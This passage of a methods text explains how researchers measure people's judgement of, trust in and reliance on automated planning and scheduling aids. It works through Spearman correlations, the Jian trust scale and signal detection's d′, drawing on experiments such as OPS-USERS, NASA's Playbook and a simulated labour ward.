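To find out how well people judge an aid's schedules, a researcher can show them schedules with known optimality gaps and compare their estimates with the actual gaps. A rank correlation shows whether people put the schedules in the right order, and the average error shows whether they tend to estimate the gaps too high or too low.

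Suppose a supervisor sees the six possible orders from the three-job example and estimates the gap for each.

| Order | True gap | Estimated gap | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-C-A | 0% | 10% | +10.0 |
| B-A-C | 5.9% | 0% | −5.9 |
| A-B-C | 35.3% | 20% | −15.3 |
| C-B-A | 41.2% | 30% | −11.2 |
| C-A-B | 70.6% | 50% | −20.6 |
| A-C-B | 76.5% | 40% | −36.5 |

The supervisor has swapped the two best schedules and the two worst. Four schedules are therefore one place out of order. Spearman's rank correlation, when there are no ties, is

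ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of schedules and d is the difference between a schedule's true rank and its estimated rank. Here it is 1 − 6 × 4 / (6 × 35) = 0.89, close to the maximum of 1. The average error is −13.2 percentage points, so the supervisor orders the schedules well but thinks they are better than they are.

Neither the average error nor the rank correlation is enough alone. Someone who estimates 38% for all six schedules has an average error close to zero but can't tell the best from the worst. The rank correlation can be perfect even when every estimate is exactly 20 points too high. Large errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average, so it helps to report the average size of the errors regardless of sign, which is 16.6 points for this supervisor.

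The average error makes sense only if people estimate the percentage gap between a schedule and the optimal one. A rating of 5 out of 7 has no true value to compare it with, so researchers can use such ratings only to test whether people rank schedules in the right order. They should calculate the correlation separately for each person before averaging, because one person may give a 5 to a schedule that another would give a 6.

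The choice of schedules also affects the results. If every schedule is within 2% of optimal, even a good judge's ratings will probably correlate weakly with the true gaps, because the schedules barely differ in quality. Almost anyone will do well if half the schedules are optimal and half are terrible. Nobody can estimate a gap below zero, so any uncertainty about an optimal schedule makes it look worse than it is. A useful test would include several schedules at each of the gaps the real aid is likely to produce.

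### Plans that the user helped to make

These tests assume that people rate the aid's proposal. If they have already edited it, a high rating may reflect the original proposal, their own improvements or the effort they put in. Feeling in charge may also affect ratings. For example, the OPS-USERS operators who could combine priorities rated their own performance highest, although their results were about the same as everyone else's.

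In *RADAR*, Grover, Sengupta and colleagues (2020) report an experiment in which people rated plans they had helped to make. The RADAR aid is for fire chiefs, but the researchers could not easily find enough chiefs to test it, so they built a similar planning aid, iPass, for students choosing a course of study at Arizona State University. Among other requirements, a valid plan needed 30 credits, three courses in the student's specialisation and a committee chair from the same field.

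The 56 participants each used one of four versions, with 13 to 15 people per group:

- The basic version reported only whether a plan was valid.
- The validation version could also explain which rule a plan broke. In *iPass*, a shorter report on the experiment, the example is a committee chair from outside the student's specialisation.
- The suggestion version could complete a partial plan and, on request, explain its suggestions.
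- The full version offered both validation and suggestions.

Each participant made two plans for randomly generated students, with 20 minutes for each. They rated three statements: that the task was simple, that the interface's feedback had helped, and "I am happy with the final Plan of Study". None of these statements was about whether the aid's suggestion was good or whether a better plan existed, and the researchers did not report an optimality gap.

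They timed how long participants took to make each plan, including time spent on the feedback form. Participants with the full version were significantly faster on both plans than those with the basic one. Neither validation nor suggestions alone made a significant difference.

Participants with the basic version were the least likely to be happy with their plans. Six people in the validation group were happy, as were half of the people in each group that received suggestions, or about seven per group. These small numbers are weak evidence that suggestions satisfied people more than validation did.

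Satisfaction was low in the basic group, probably because many of its members never managed to make a valid plan. People with the full version, who found this easier, commented more on their personal preferences. The statement about being happy with the plan therefore seems to have measured different things in different groups.

Participants who received suggestions asked for them about four times per plan and then deleted many of the suggested items, so they were rating plans that they and the aid had made together. If effort and ownership were the main influences on the ratings, the basic group should have been happiest, since its members did all the planning themselves. But many of that group's plans were invalid, so the experiment can't show how much ownership adds when plans are equally good.

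Participants rarely opened the explanations, averaging 0.14 times each in the suggestion group and 0.91 in the full group, or roughly 2 and 13 openings in total if each group had 14 people. Grover and colleagues had expected explanations to teach people the rules and help them make the second plan faster. Because the explanations were used so little, the ratings and times provide little evidence about whether they were any good.

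A researcher could measure ownership directly by asking people to rate the aid's suggestion before they edit it and the final plan afterwards. Someone else would then rate both plans without knowing who made them. Suppose the planner's rating rises from 4 to 6, while the outsider rates both plans 4 and the two plans have equal optimality gaps. The planner's two extra points could come from pride in the work or from knowing something about the situation that the outsider does not.

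### Watching the solver improve its answer

The way a plan is presented can raise its rating even when people haven't changed the plan. *Increasing User Trust in Optimisation through Feedback and Interaction*, a paper from the early 2020s by Liu, Marriott and colleagues, describes two experiments with a solver, the part of a planning aid that searches for a good schedule. The problem was to send electricians to customers at the required times while keeping the total distance as short as possible.

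The researchers prepared all the solutions in advance to control their quality. The "good" solver returned the best solution that real software had found in up to 30 minutes, and the "poor" solver returned one 30% longer. In the first experiment, 28 people evaluated both solvers with and without a progress display, which animated the solutions found along the way and plotted their distances as a falling line.

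For each combination of solver and display, participants rated the quality of four solutions on a scale from 1 to 7. They then answered seven questions about the solver, including how well it performed its function, how well they understood its strategy and how much they trusted it overall.

| Comparison of the two solvers | Without the progress display | With the progress display |
|---|---|---|
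| Participants who rated the poor solver's solutions at least as highly | 2 of 28 | 6 of 28 |
| Participants who trusted the poor solver more | 5 of 28 | 13 of 28 |

The display significantly raised quality and trust ratings for the poor solver (p < 0.001) but not for the good one, whose ratings were already high. The solutions were no better with the display, so the ratings became less accurate, trust ratings more so than quality ratings. Even with the display, 22 of the 28 participants rated the good solver's solutions higher, although nearly half of all participants trusted the poor solver more.

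People could learn little from the falling line about how good the final solution was. The solver reported a new solution only when it was better than the previous one, so the line could only fall. The researchers had also scaled the charts to make the slopes look similar for both solvers, because people in pilot tests had judged quality by the slope. One participant still called a falling line "always a good sign".

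A chart of a solver's progress shows only how far it has improved on its starting point. Suppose the shortest route is 100 km. A solver that starts at 110 km and reaches 100 km has found the best answer but cut the distance by only 9%. The chart looks more impressive for a solver that starts at 200 km and stops at 130 km, because it has cut the distance by 35%, even though its route is 30 km longer than the shortest one.

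Participants also rated the poor solver as less consistent, although it was always 30% worse than the good one. Liu and colleagues suspect that people recognised some of its solutions as bad and mistook others for good ones. That fits the route experiments, in which people often missed gaps of around this size.

### Trying to beat the solver

The second experiment gave some participants a way to test the solutions. It added a "medium" solver, whose solutions were 15% longer than the good solver's, and divided 30 people into three groups of 10. One group could only inspect the solutions. Another could drag customers to a different electrician or to a different place in the order. The last group could also press a button that found the best order of visits for a single electrician.

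All three groups rated the poor solver significantly below the other two on solution quality and trust. People who could only look at solutions did not rate the medium solver significantly below the good one, and half of them trusted the medium solver more. Both groups that could edit solutions rated the good solver higher than the medium one on both measures, and nobody with the extra button trusted the medium solver more.

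People who could interact using the button rated the good solver higher and the medium solver lower than people who could only look. These changes followed the real difference in quality. If involvement had just made people feel attached to the solutions, both sets of ratings should have risen.

People seem to have treated the task as a challenge to find a better solution. Nobody who could only drag customers improved on the good solver, but on average these participants improved 2.4 of the medium solver's 6 solutions and 3.6 of the poor solver's 6. Those with the button improved 3 of the medium solver's solutions and 5 of the poor solver's. Many participants said they trusted a solver more after trying and failing to beat it.

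Participants' improvements showed which solver was worse but understated the difference. People with the button shortened the poor solver's solutions by 10.5% on average, which would still leave a route that started 30% longer than the solver's best solution about 16% longer. One person with the button also shortened one of the good solver's solutions by 3.8%. The good solver's solutions were therefore the best the software had found but not always the best possible, and some of the true optimality gaps were larger than the nominal 15% and 30%.

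Someone who makes only small edits can also miss a better schedule. Suppose two workers must finish jobs lasting 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 hours as early as possible. If the first worker takes jobs of 3, 2 and 2 hours and the second takes the other two, the work finishes after 7 hours. Moving any one job to the other worker doesn't shorten this, but swapping the first worker's 3-hour job for the second's 2-hour job lets both finish in 6 hours. A person who tried moving each job in turn could therefore conclude that the schedule was optimal, even though it takes 16.7% longer than the best one.

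The comparisons between groups are fairly weak evidence because each group had ten people and the p-values for quality and trust were between 0.02 and 0.05. Participants without relevant expertise also spent longer evaluating solutions when they could edit them, so the extra time may explain some of their better judgement. Liu and colleagues note that participants lost nothing by trusting a bad solution. Participants also had a clear goal and saw the total distance after every edit, so a ward manager balancing overtime against nurses' preferences might learn less from moving shifts around.

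### Checking whether ratings follow quality or presentation

A researcher can test whether presentation affects ratings by showing the same schedules in different displays. Suppose that, on a seven-point scale, people rate a schedule with a 15% gap only 0.2 points below an optimal one, but adding a progress chart raises either rating by 0.8 points. The chart then has four times as much effect as a substantial difference in quality, so if two aids used different displays, the difference in their ratings would mostly reflect the displays.

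People's beliefs about who or what made a schedule may also affect how optimal they rate it. *How Optimal is Too Optimal?* reports experiments in which people judged other problem solvers' routes and expected human solutions to be less optimal than algorithmic ones. Telling participants that software made a schedule might therefore raise its rating before they have looked at it closely. Randomly labelling identical schedules as made by software or by a colleague would measure this effect.

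Ratings of optimality are most informative when people know the objective function, can see what contributes to the score, and can compare several schedules or try their own changes. Large gaps between a schedule and the optimum are also much easier to judge than small ones. A ward manager who sees one finished roster of 300 shifts, from an aid that is usually within 2% of optimal, has little basis for rating the roster's optimality and may go by how tidy it looks or what they already think of the aid. The manager can still report broken rules and their own satisfaction with the roster, but the researcher should calculate the optimality gap from the roster.

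## Trust questionnaires and whether they agree with behaviour

Trust questionnaires measure trust in an aid as a whole, so researchers can use them to compare aids or to track a person's attitude over time. The scores reflect large differences between systems, but they poorly predict how much a particular person will rely on a system.

### The Jian scale

The most widely used trust questionnaire has 12 statements. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, based it on people's judgements of words rather than a theory of trust. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English described trust and distrust and sorted a long list of words, which helped the researchers choose 96. Another 120 people rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust. Some thought about trust in general, some about trust between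 people, and some about trust in automated systems. Finally, participants rated how similar pairs of words were, and the researchers used these ratings to sort the words into 12 groups and write a statement for each.

Seven of the statements are favourable, such as "The system is reliable", and the other five are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive". People rate each one from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely).

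Suppose a supervisor rates a planning aid 5 on every favourable statement and 2 on every unfavourable one. Researchers might score these answers in any of three ways.

| Method | Calculation | Result | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, with unfavourable answers reversed (2 becomes 6) | (7 × 5 + 5 × 6) / 12 | 5.4 | 1 to 7 |
| Favourable total minus unfavourable total | 35 − 10 | 25 | −28 to 44 |
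| Separate averages | 35 / 7 and 10 / 5 | Trust 5, distrust 2 | 1 to 7 each |

The first two methods give the same information, because adding 40 to the difference and dividing by 12 gives the average. Separate averages for trust and distrust make sense if the two are not just opposite ends of one scale.

Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust were opposites, because words that people rated as close to trust were almost always far from distrust (r ≈ −0.95). But that correlation is about what the words mean, and a person can still both trust and distrust the same aid. For example, a dispatcher can find a route planner reliable in clear weather and be wary of it near storms.

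Later tests favour scoring trust and distrust separately. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems. A model with separate trust and distrust scores fitted their answers acceptably, but a model with a single score did not. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found that the questionnaire statements fell into two groups. They caution that the wording could have caused this split, since people may answer favourable and unfavourable statements differently.

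Expert reviewers for a scale database at George Mason University (2025) point out that when Jian and colleagues built the scale, they tested words, did not report how they turned them into statements, and may never have tested the statements themselves. The reviewers add that the word groups behind the scale seem to match the results for trust between people. That might explain why a questionnaire about machines asks whether they are deceptive or have integrity.

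McGrath and colleagues later tested the scale in two studies with 270 people each. Participants read a description of an AI system, such as a self-driving car or a virtual assistant. Those who read about a system that performed well or acted with integrity gave much higher trust scores than those who read about a worse one. The scale can therefore detect large differences, at least between systems that people have only read about.

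### Why scores may be too high

Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’*, found that the original scale skews answers towards positive ratings. They also found at least 100 reports that used the scale unaltered.

The wording is one plausible cause. Most people would hesitate to call scheduling software "deceptive", even if they did not know whether its schedules were good. Suppose someone with no opinion about a new aid answers 4 to all seven favourable statements, but answers 1 to the five unfavourable ones because they sound like accusations. Each 1 is reverse-scored as 7, so the average is (7 × 4 + 5 × 7) / 12 = 5.25, which looks like considerable trust.

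The order of the statements could matter too. The five unfavourable ones come first, and someone who has just rejected them may be inclined to agree with the favourable ones that follow. Researchers could test both explanations by shuffling the statements for some participants and giving others milder wording.

A constant upward bias does little harm when researchers compare two aids with the same questionnaire, because it raises both scores equally. It matters more when they treat a score of 5.25 as evidence that people trust an aid enough, or when so many people score near 7 that a better aid has little room to score higher.

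### Asking one question repeatedly

Answering 12 statements interrupts a task, so researchers usually wait until the end. To follow trust as it changes, they can ask a single question every few minutes. This is quick, but Kohn and colleagues warn that novice researchers tend to write their own trust measures without validating them. McGrath and colleagues offer a three-statement version of the Jian scale, covering whether people are confident in the system, find it reliable and can trust it. In their studies it distinguished good systems from bad ones about as well as the full scale, but it cannot give a separate distrust score because all three statements are favourable.

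Repeated trust ratings don't always track how the automation performs. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) asked 80 people to judge whether each of 300 images contained more orange or blue pixels. An automated assistant gave advice on every image, and participants learned the right answer each time. In half of the design, the assistant's reliability rose in steps from 50% to 100%, and in the other half it fell from 100% to 50%. Participants rated their trust after every ten images.

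People who began with the reliable assistant trusted it more throughout, but average trust in both groups stayed flat as reliability changed. Participants' accuracy rose and fell with the assistant's, which suggests that they kept following its advice. They may have formed an opinion early and stopped revising it. Answering the same question 30 times may also have led them to repeat their previous answer. The average could also have stayed flat because some people's trust rose while others' fell.

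### Trust or ease of use in NASA's Playbook

People can also give software a high score on the Jian scale because it is pleasant to use. In *The Role of Trust and Usability in Enabling Spaceflight Crew Autonomy*, Marquez, Sullivan and Karasinski tested NASA's Playbook software with 31 people, most of whom had little scheduling experience. One group placed 24 activities on a nearly empty timeline for a space crew. The other group had to fit the higher-priority activities into a timeline that already held most of the 24. After nine such problems, participants completed the Jian scale and a 26-item questionnaire about their experience with the software.

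In this experiment, Playbook highlighted activities that broke a constraint but did not suggest schedules, so there was no acceptance rate to compare with participants' trust scores.

The average trust score was 5.94 out of 7, with almost no difference between the groups. Participants averaged 5.40 on the favourable statements and 1.27 on the unfavourable ones. The unfavourable average becomes 6.73 when reversed, which raises the overall score about half a point above the favourable average. Trust was high either way, but part of the overall score comes from participants disagreeing that NASA's timeline software is underhanded.

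Trust scores rose with every aspect of user experience that the questionnaire measured.

| Aspect of user experience | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Attractiveness | 0.69 |
| Dependability | 0.67 |
| Efficiency | 0.64 |
| Stimulation | 0.59 |
| Novelty | 0.51 |
| Perspicuity (how easy it is to understand) | 0.41 |

Trust did not correlate significantly with workload, scheduling experience, confidence with technology or a general disposition to trust. These results are weak evidence that the factors don't matter, because with about 30 people a correlation has to reach roughly 0.36 to be statistically significant. Marquez and colleagues also caution that workload and experience probably varied too little to support strong claims.

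The correlations between usability and trust ratings may mean that good usability helps people learn to trust a system, or that both questionnaires partly measured whether people liked Playbook. The correlation with dependability is unsurprising, since the Jian scale also asks whether the system is dependable. But attractiveness and novelty also correlated with trust, even though they have no obvious bearing on whether Playbook catches every broken constraint. Participants also completed both questionnaires after the last problem, so someone who felt good about the software by then could have rated it higher on everything.

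Playbook's checks worked consistently throughout, so participants had little reason to differ in how accurate they thought it was, but they could differ much more in how easily they dragged activities around the screen. The trust scores are therefore better evidence that people liked using Playbook than that they would trust its checks when a mistake could harm a crew. However, even the strongest correlation with usability leaves about half of the variation in trust unexplained, so the scores don't reflect usability alone.

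An experiment could vary accuracy and ease of use independently to separate their effects on trust scores. If an awkward interface lowered the scores as much as a string of missed violations did, they would be a poor way to judge whether a crew trusted the software appropriately.

### Raising and lowering trust before a mission

In the most detailed experiment on trust in a planning aid, Clare tried to change participants' trust and then recorded what they did. The 48 participants, students and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, each ran two 20-minute missions in OPS-USERS, the simulator in which one person uses a planning aid to supervise several unmanned vehicles.

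Before the missions, 16 people read six favourable comments about the aid from earlier users, 16 read six complaints, and 16 read neither. Psychologists call such advance influence "priming". Clare predicted its effects with a computer model of how trust, workload and intervention affect one another.

Clare used ratings of satisfaction with the aid's plans to estimate, for the model, how far the comments would shift trust. In an earlier experiment, operators had rated their satisfaction at 2.82 out of 5 on average. The six who wrote the favourable comments averaged 3.16, and the six who wrote the complaints averaged 2.16. Clare therefore assumed that reading praise would raise initial trust by 12% and that reading complaints would lower it by 23%.

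The aid's plans were good but not optimal, so the model predicted that less trusting operators would intervene more and search more of the map. It predicted area coverage of 68.6% after complaints, 62.7% with no comments and 60.3% after praise.

This prediction used satisfaction as a stand-in for trust. But people who rate their satisfaction after a mission are judging plans they have already seen, so their ratings are closer to perceived optimality than to trust. The prediction also depended on people who read a complaint becoming as dissatisfied as the person who wrote it.

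During the missions, operators rated their trust in the aid from 1 to 7 every two minutes. They completed the Jian scale after both missions.

| Measure | After praise, compared with after complaints |
|---|---|
| Trust before the two missions | 20.7% higher (p = 0.002) |
| Average trust during the missions | 24.2% higher (p < 0.001) |
| Jian scale at the end | No significant difference among the three groups (p = 0.371) |
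| Area covered | No significant difference among the three groups (p = 0.984) |

Most of the effect came from praise, since operators who read complaints did not trust the aid significantly less than those who read nothing. The percentages depend on how the scale is numbered. A rating of 5 is 25% higher than a rating of 4, but on a scale from 0 to 6 the same answers would be 4 and 3, a difference of 33%.

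Priming changed what people said about the aid but not how much of the map they searched, and the predicted advantage of 8.3 percentage points in area coverage did not appear in the group as a whole. Among the 30 people who seldom played video games, priming changed trust ratings but had no significant effect on how often they replanned, how many search tasks they created or how much area they covered.

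Clare takes the final questionnaire as evidence that the effect of priming wore off as operators gained experience. That is plausible, but the instrument had changed as well as the timing. The Jian scale's twelve statements, some of them about deception and integrity, may be less sensitive to comments about plan quality than a direct question about trust in the aid. Repeating the single question alongside the Jian scale at the end would have helped to separate these explanations.

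Clare reports Jian scores by military experience, calculated as the favourable total minus the unfavourable total. Combining those figures gives an average of about 12.9, or 4.4 on the 1-to-7 scale, well below Playbook's 5.94. OPS-USERS made plans that people could disagree with, and 35% of the operators wrote that they wanted to assign vehicles to tasks themselves.

#### Mistakes, gamers and obedience

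Operators who had read complaints covered as much area as the others but made serious mistakes more often. In 14 of the 96 missions, the operator destroyed a friendly target or fired when the rules forbade it, and 11 of those missions were from this group. Clare suspects that these operators had less attention to spare, because they were much slower to answer two of the messages sent during the mission. But the 11 missions could have come from as few as six people, so the difference is less certain than if 11 different people had made the mistakes.

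Priming seems to have had a different effect on the 18 frequent gamers. Those who had read complaints replanned more often, created more search tasks and covered 66.0% of the area, compared with 59.6% for those who had read praise. *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, the journal article about the experiment, presents this as a 10% improvement in performance. But the comparison is between groups of only five and six gamers, the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.086), and Clare chose to look at gamers separately after seeing other results. The finding is a good reason to run a larger experiment with gamers, but not yet a good reason to change how operators are chosen or trained.

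Clare also compared the operators with a mission in which a person simply obeyed the aid. That mission covered 56.2% of the area, while the operators averaged 63.0% and the best reached 85.0%. Operators covered more than 56.2% in 80 of their 96 missions. If area coverage was the goal, complete reliance would have been a mistake for most of them, and a trust score near 7 would have been a reason for concern.

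#### What repeated ratings added

Average trust fell during the missions, which a single rating at the end could not have shown. Afterwards, 42% of operators said their trust had decreased, 17% said it had increased, and 21% said it had both increased and decreased.

The timing of the fall in trust was related to performance. In the 17 missions with the highest coverage, trust started fairly low and stayed there. In the 15 with the lowest coverage, it started higher and then dropped. Mean trust over the whole mission did not differ significantly between the two sets. Clare argues that the successful operators recognised the aid's limits early, while the others realised too late. The ratings fit that account, but operators who were doing badly may also have lost trust because they blamed the aid.

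Clare tested two other changes, both to a chart of area coverage. The first was to a reference line, which reached 53.2% by the end of the mission for half of the operators and 76.6% for the other half. All of them believed the line showed the average for previous users. Those with the higher line reported 30% less confidence in their own performance, and many wrote that they felt frustrated or under pressure. But they did not trust the aid significantly less or cover more area. The second change was a two-minute lag in the chart, which each operator had in one mission. It did not significantly change trust or area coverage. Operators can evidently feel that a mission is going badly without distrusting the planning aid, so a question about one can't replace a question about the other.

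### Army aviators and four automated tasks

A US Army laboratory compared trust scores with three kinds of behaviour. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 Army aviators track a target, manage resources, monitor systems and handle communications at the same time in a flight-related simulation. The aviators could hand any of the four tasks to automation, which was 70% reliable in some trials and 90% in others. They completed the Jian scale after each of four five-minute trials.

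The researchers counted switching the automation on without a prompt as delegation, and switching it on after a prompt as compliance. They also recorded reliance, the share of time the automation was on.

Trust scores did not significantly predict any of the three. Task type was a much better guide to delegation. Each task came up 68 times, once per aviator per trial. The aviators delegated resource management 59 times and target tracking 51 times, but communications only 25 times and system monitoring 24 times. Compliance depended on workload, with workload ratings averaging 20.8 when aviators followed a prompt and 15.9 when they didn't.

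Aviators who reported a greater general tendency to trust automation also gave higher scores on the Jian trust scale (p = 0.047), but neither questionnaire predicted what they did.

Ranes and colleagues conclude that questionnaires alone are not enough to predict how aviators use automation. The experiment supports this for its own tasks, but it can't show that trust had no effect. With 17 people, a simple correlation would have to be about 0.48 or stronger to be statistically significant. The aviators also used the automation about as much at 70% reliability as at 90%, perhaps because both were good enough to help in a busy five minutes. The automation did four different jobs, but the aviators gave only one set of trust answers per trial, so someone who trusted it with tracking but not with communications could not say so.

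None of these tasks required anyone to approve a plan. A planning aid that produces one schedule a day would give people more time to think, so trust might influence their decisions more.

### How strong is the correlation?

Experiments with a few dozen people can easily miss a modest relationship between trust and behaviour. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, pooled correlations from earlier research between people's trust ratings and how often they used automation or agreed with it. The weighted average correlation was 0.15, so differences in trust accounted for roughly 2% of the variation in behaviour (0.15 squared).

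With a correlation of 0.15, someone whose trust is above the median has about a 55% chance of also being above the median in reliance, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. This assumes that both measures follow a bell curve.

The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. The highest is weak evidence that trust and behaviour sometimes match closely, because it came from a study with six participants that also produced a correlation of −0.16. Patton combined studies of very different systems and counted some groups of participants more than once, so the average roughly summarises the literature but is not an estimate for planning aids. The average is still far too low to justify using a trust score in place of a behavioural measure, or the reverse.

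A later review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), likewise describes the average correlation between the two across people as "quite low". It also covers experiments that changed how reliable the automation was. Greater reliability increased both trust ratings and use of the automation, but trust rose twice as fast as use.

These findings are compatible because the correlation is based on differences between people, whereas the reliability experiments measure how the average changes when the automation improves. Suppose one supervisor rates their trust in an aid at 6 and accepts 50% of its schedules, while another rates it at 3 and accepts 80%. After an upgrade, their ratings rise to 7 and 4, and their acceptance rates to 60% and 90%. The more trusting supervisor still accepts fewer schedules, even though trust and acceptance rose for both. A manager could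 take the rise in trust as a hint that the upgrade had helped, but would be wrong to assume that the supervisor with the higher score relied more on the aid.

Trust scores agree much better with what people say they will do than with what they actually do. In the first two studies by McGrath and colleagues, statistical models that included trust scores explained more than 70% of the variation in people's intentions to use the systems. But people answered the trust and intention questions in one sitting, about systems they never used. They faced no scheduling problems or interruptions, and had no manual plan of their own to fall back on.

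How closely people monitor automation may reflect their trust slightly better than how often they use it. Patton found an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and monitoring inferred from eye movements, so people who trusted the automation more tended to look at it less. That average comes from three correlations in only two studies, one of which had six participants.

### Why trust and reliance diverge

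Some of the gap comes from real influences on behaviour, and some from the way researchers measure trust and reliance.

A heavy workload can make people rely on an aid more even if they don't trust it more. One of Clare's operators wrote, "If there was a lot happening it was easier to just trust". Patton's review found no consistent effect of workload on trust ratings. In one study trust was higher under a heavier load, in another it was lower, and in a third it didn't change.

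Patton's experiments support the idea in Gao and Lee's model that people weigh their trust in automation against their confidence in themselves. In the first experiment, set in a simulated warehouse, participants used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in doing the task unaided. Patton found a similar relationship when participants had to detect hostile ships. A supervisor who rates the aid 6 and their own scheduling 7 may therefore rely on it less than a new colleague who rates the aid 4 and themselves 2. A researcher with only the trust scores would expect the opposite. Measuring self-confidence as well requires only one extra question.

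Self-confidence matters only if people can choose whether to use the aid. A ward manager who must publish a 300-shift roster by noon could distrust the aid and still approve its roster every week. Marquez and colleagues note that space crews often use specialised tools with no alternative, so heavy use would be weak evidence that a crew trusted the tool.

Acceptance rates and trust ratings can differ because they cover different periods, even when trust guides each decision. Suppose a supervisor trusts an aid and accepts its first 18 schedules. The next one causes a costly delay, so the supervisor rejects the last schedule and then gives the aid a very low trust score of 2. The acceptance rate is still at least 90%. Both measures are accurate, but the rate covers the whole month and the score mostly reflects its last two days. A trust rating just before each decision would better capture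 the attitude that influenced it, although repeated questions might also make people examine the schedules more carefully than usual.

A correlation will also be weak if people barely differ. If nine supervisors accept all 20 schedules and a tenth accepts 19, the result depends entirely on how that one person happens to rate the aid. A narrow spread of trust scores has a similar effect. Suppose trust and reliance have a correlation of r in a varied group of people. In a group with a narrower range of trust, but otherwise the same relationship, the expected correlation is

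r × k / √(1 − r² + r² × k²)

where k is the standard deviation of trust in the narrower group divided by that in the varied one. If r is 0.5 and the spread is half as wide, the correlation falls to 0.28, even though an extra point of trust has exactly the same effect on reliance. A group of volunteers who all like new software could produce such a result.

Researchers can get more variation by testing people with different levels of experience and by including some schedules that are clearly worse than others. They can also match the question to the decision. A supervisor's answer to "How much do you trust this aid to handle tomorrow's breakdowns?" is more likely to predict whether they accept tomorrow's repair schedule than their ratings of 12 statements about the system as a whole.

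## Scoring reliance against the quality of the plan

Two people with the same acceptance rate can differ greatly in how appropriately they rely on an aid. Suppose an aid suggests 100 schedules to each of two supervisors, Ana and Ben, and 80 of the schedules are good. Ana accepts 76 good schedules and 4 poor ones, while Ben accepts 64 good ones and 16 poor ones. Both have an acceptance rate of 80%, but Ana makes the appropriate decision 92 times and Ben only 68 times.

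| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Good schedules accepted | 76 of 80 (95%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Poor schedules accepted | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| All schedules accepted | 80% | 80% |
| Appropriate decisions | 92 of 100 | 68 of 100 |

Conditional acceptance rates, calculated separately for good and poor schedules, distinguish the two kinds of mistake. Ana refuses 5% of the good schedules, which is underreliance, and accepts 20% of the poor ones, which is overreliance. Ben accepts 80% of each, so his decisions don't depend on a schedule's quality. If he had accepted every schedule, he would have made more appropriate decisions, 80 in total.

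*Traffic Flow Management Tools* (Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis, 2017) describes an earlier laboratory study by Wiegmann in which some participants agreed with an aid about as often as they believed it was right. If an aid is right 80% of the time and people agree with it on a random 80% of occasions, they make the right choice in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases.

Conditional rates also help when the aid changes. Suppose an update makes the aid worse, so that only half of its schedules are good, and each supervisor's conditional rates stay the same as before. Ana's overall acceptance rate falls to 57.5%, while Ben's stays at 80%. A manager who saw only those figures might worry about Ana, although she still decides appropriately 87.5% of the time and Ben now does so only half the time.

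### Judgement and willingness to accept

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, combines the two conditional rates into a measure of judgement. It assumes that each schedule gives the user an impression of its quality. Good schedules make a better impression on average, but the impressions overlap, and the user accepts any schedule whose impression is above a personal threshold. If both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is

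d′ = z(share of good schedules accepted) − z(share of poor schedules accepted)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For Ana, d′ is 1.64 − (−0.84), or about 2.5. For Ben it is 0.84 − 0.84 = 0. Lowering the threshold raises both acceptance rates but leaves d′ unchanged, so a person can become more willing to accept schedules without becoming any better or worse at judging them.

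The pooled choices from the route-choice experiment described earlier give a d′ of about 0.9, so participants could tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones, but much less well than Ana could.

The measure needs a fair number of both good and poor schedules. If someone accepts every good schedule and no poor ones, d′ is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to each count of accepted schedules and 1 to each total. With that correction, a perfect judge of 80 good and 20 poor schedules gets a d′ of 4.5, whereas a perfect judge of 8 good and 2 poor ones gets only 2.6. Poor schedules may be rare in a workplace, so a researcher there might have to wait months for a usable estimate or plant poor schedules.

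### Good and poor advice on a labour ward

In *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care*, Gombolay, Yang and colleagues (2018) asked 24 nurses and physicians to run a simulated labour ward as its resource nurse, who assigns a nurse and a room to each patient. Each participant completed four ten-minute rounds, two with advice from a small robot and two with advice from a computer. By design, each adviser gave good suggestions in one round and poor ones in the other. Participants had to accept or reject each suggestion without being told whether the round's advice was good or poor.

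To generate the good advice, the researchers trained a model on about 3,000 decisions by seven other resource nurses. The model compared possible assignments in pairs, ranked them by how many comparisons they won, and recommended the top one. The poor advice came from the bottom of the ranking. Some of it was infeasible, such as moving a new patient into an occupied room. The rest was feasible but unwise, such as giving a new patient to a nurse who was already caring for others.

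| Adviser | Good advice accepted | Poor advice accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 188 of 208 (90.4%) | 26 of 204 (12.7%) | 2.4 |
| Computer | 176 of 203 (86.7%) | 21 of 214 (9.8%) | 2.4 |

Participants accepted 411 of the 829 suggestions, just under 50%. They judged the advice about as well as Ana judges her schedules (the d′ values here come from pooling everyone's decisions), although the acceptance rate alone could suggest that they distrusted the aid or were guessing. They typically decided about two seconds after the spoken advice ended, so a fast response isn't always careless.

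Participants also reported more trust after good advice, averaging 5.17 out of 7 on the Jian scale, compared with 3.22 after poor advice. They trusted the robot and the computer almost equally.

The experiment probably makes the task look easier than it usually is. The poor suggestions were among the worst available, and each concerned a single assignment that an experienced nurse could assess at a glance. The quality of the advice also stayed the same throughout a round, so someone who noticed two absurd suggestions could reject the rest without thinking and get a high d′ just for recognising a bad round. Mixing good and poor suggestions within a round would test whether people can judge each one.

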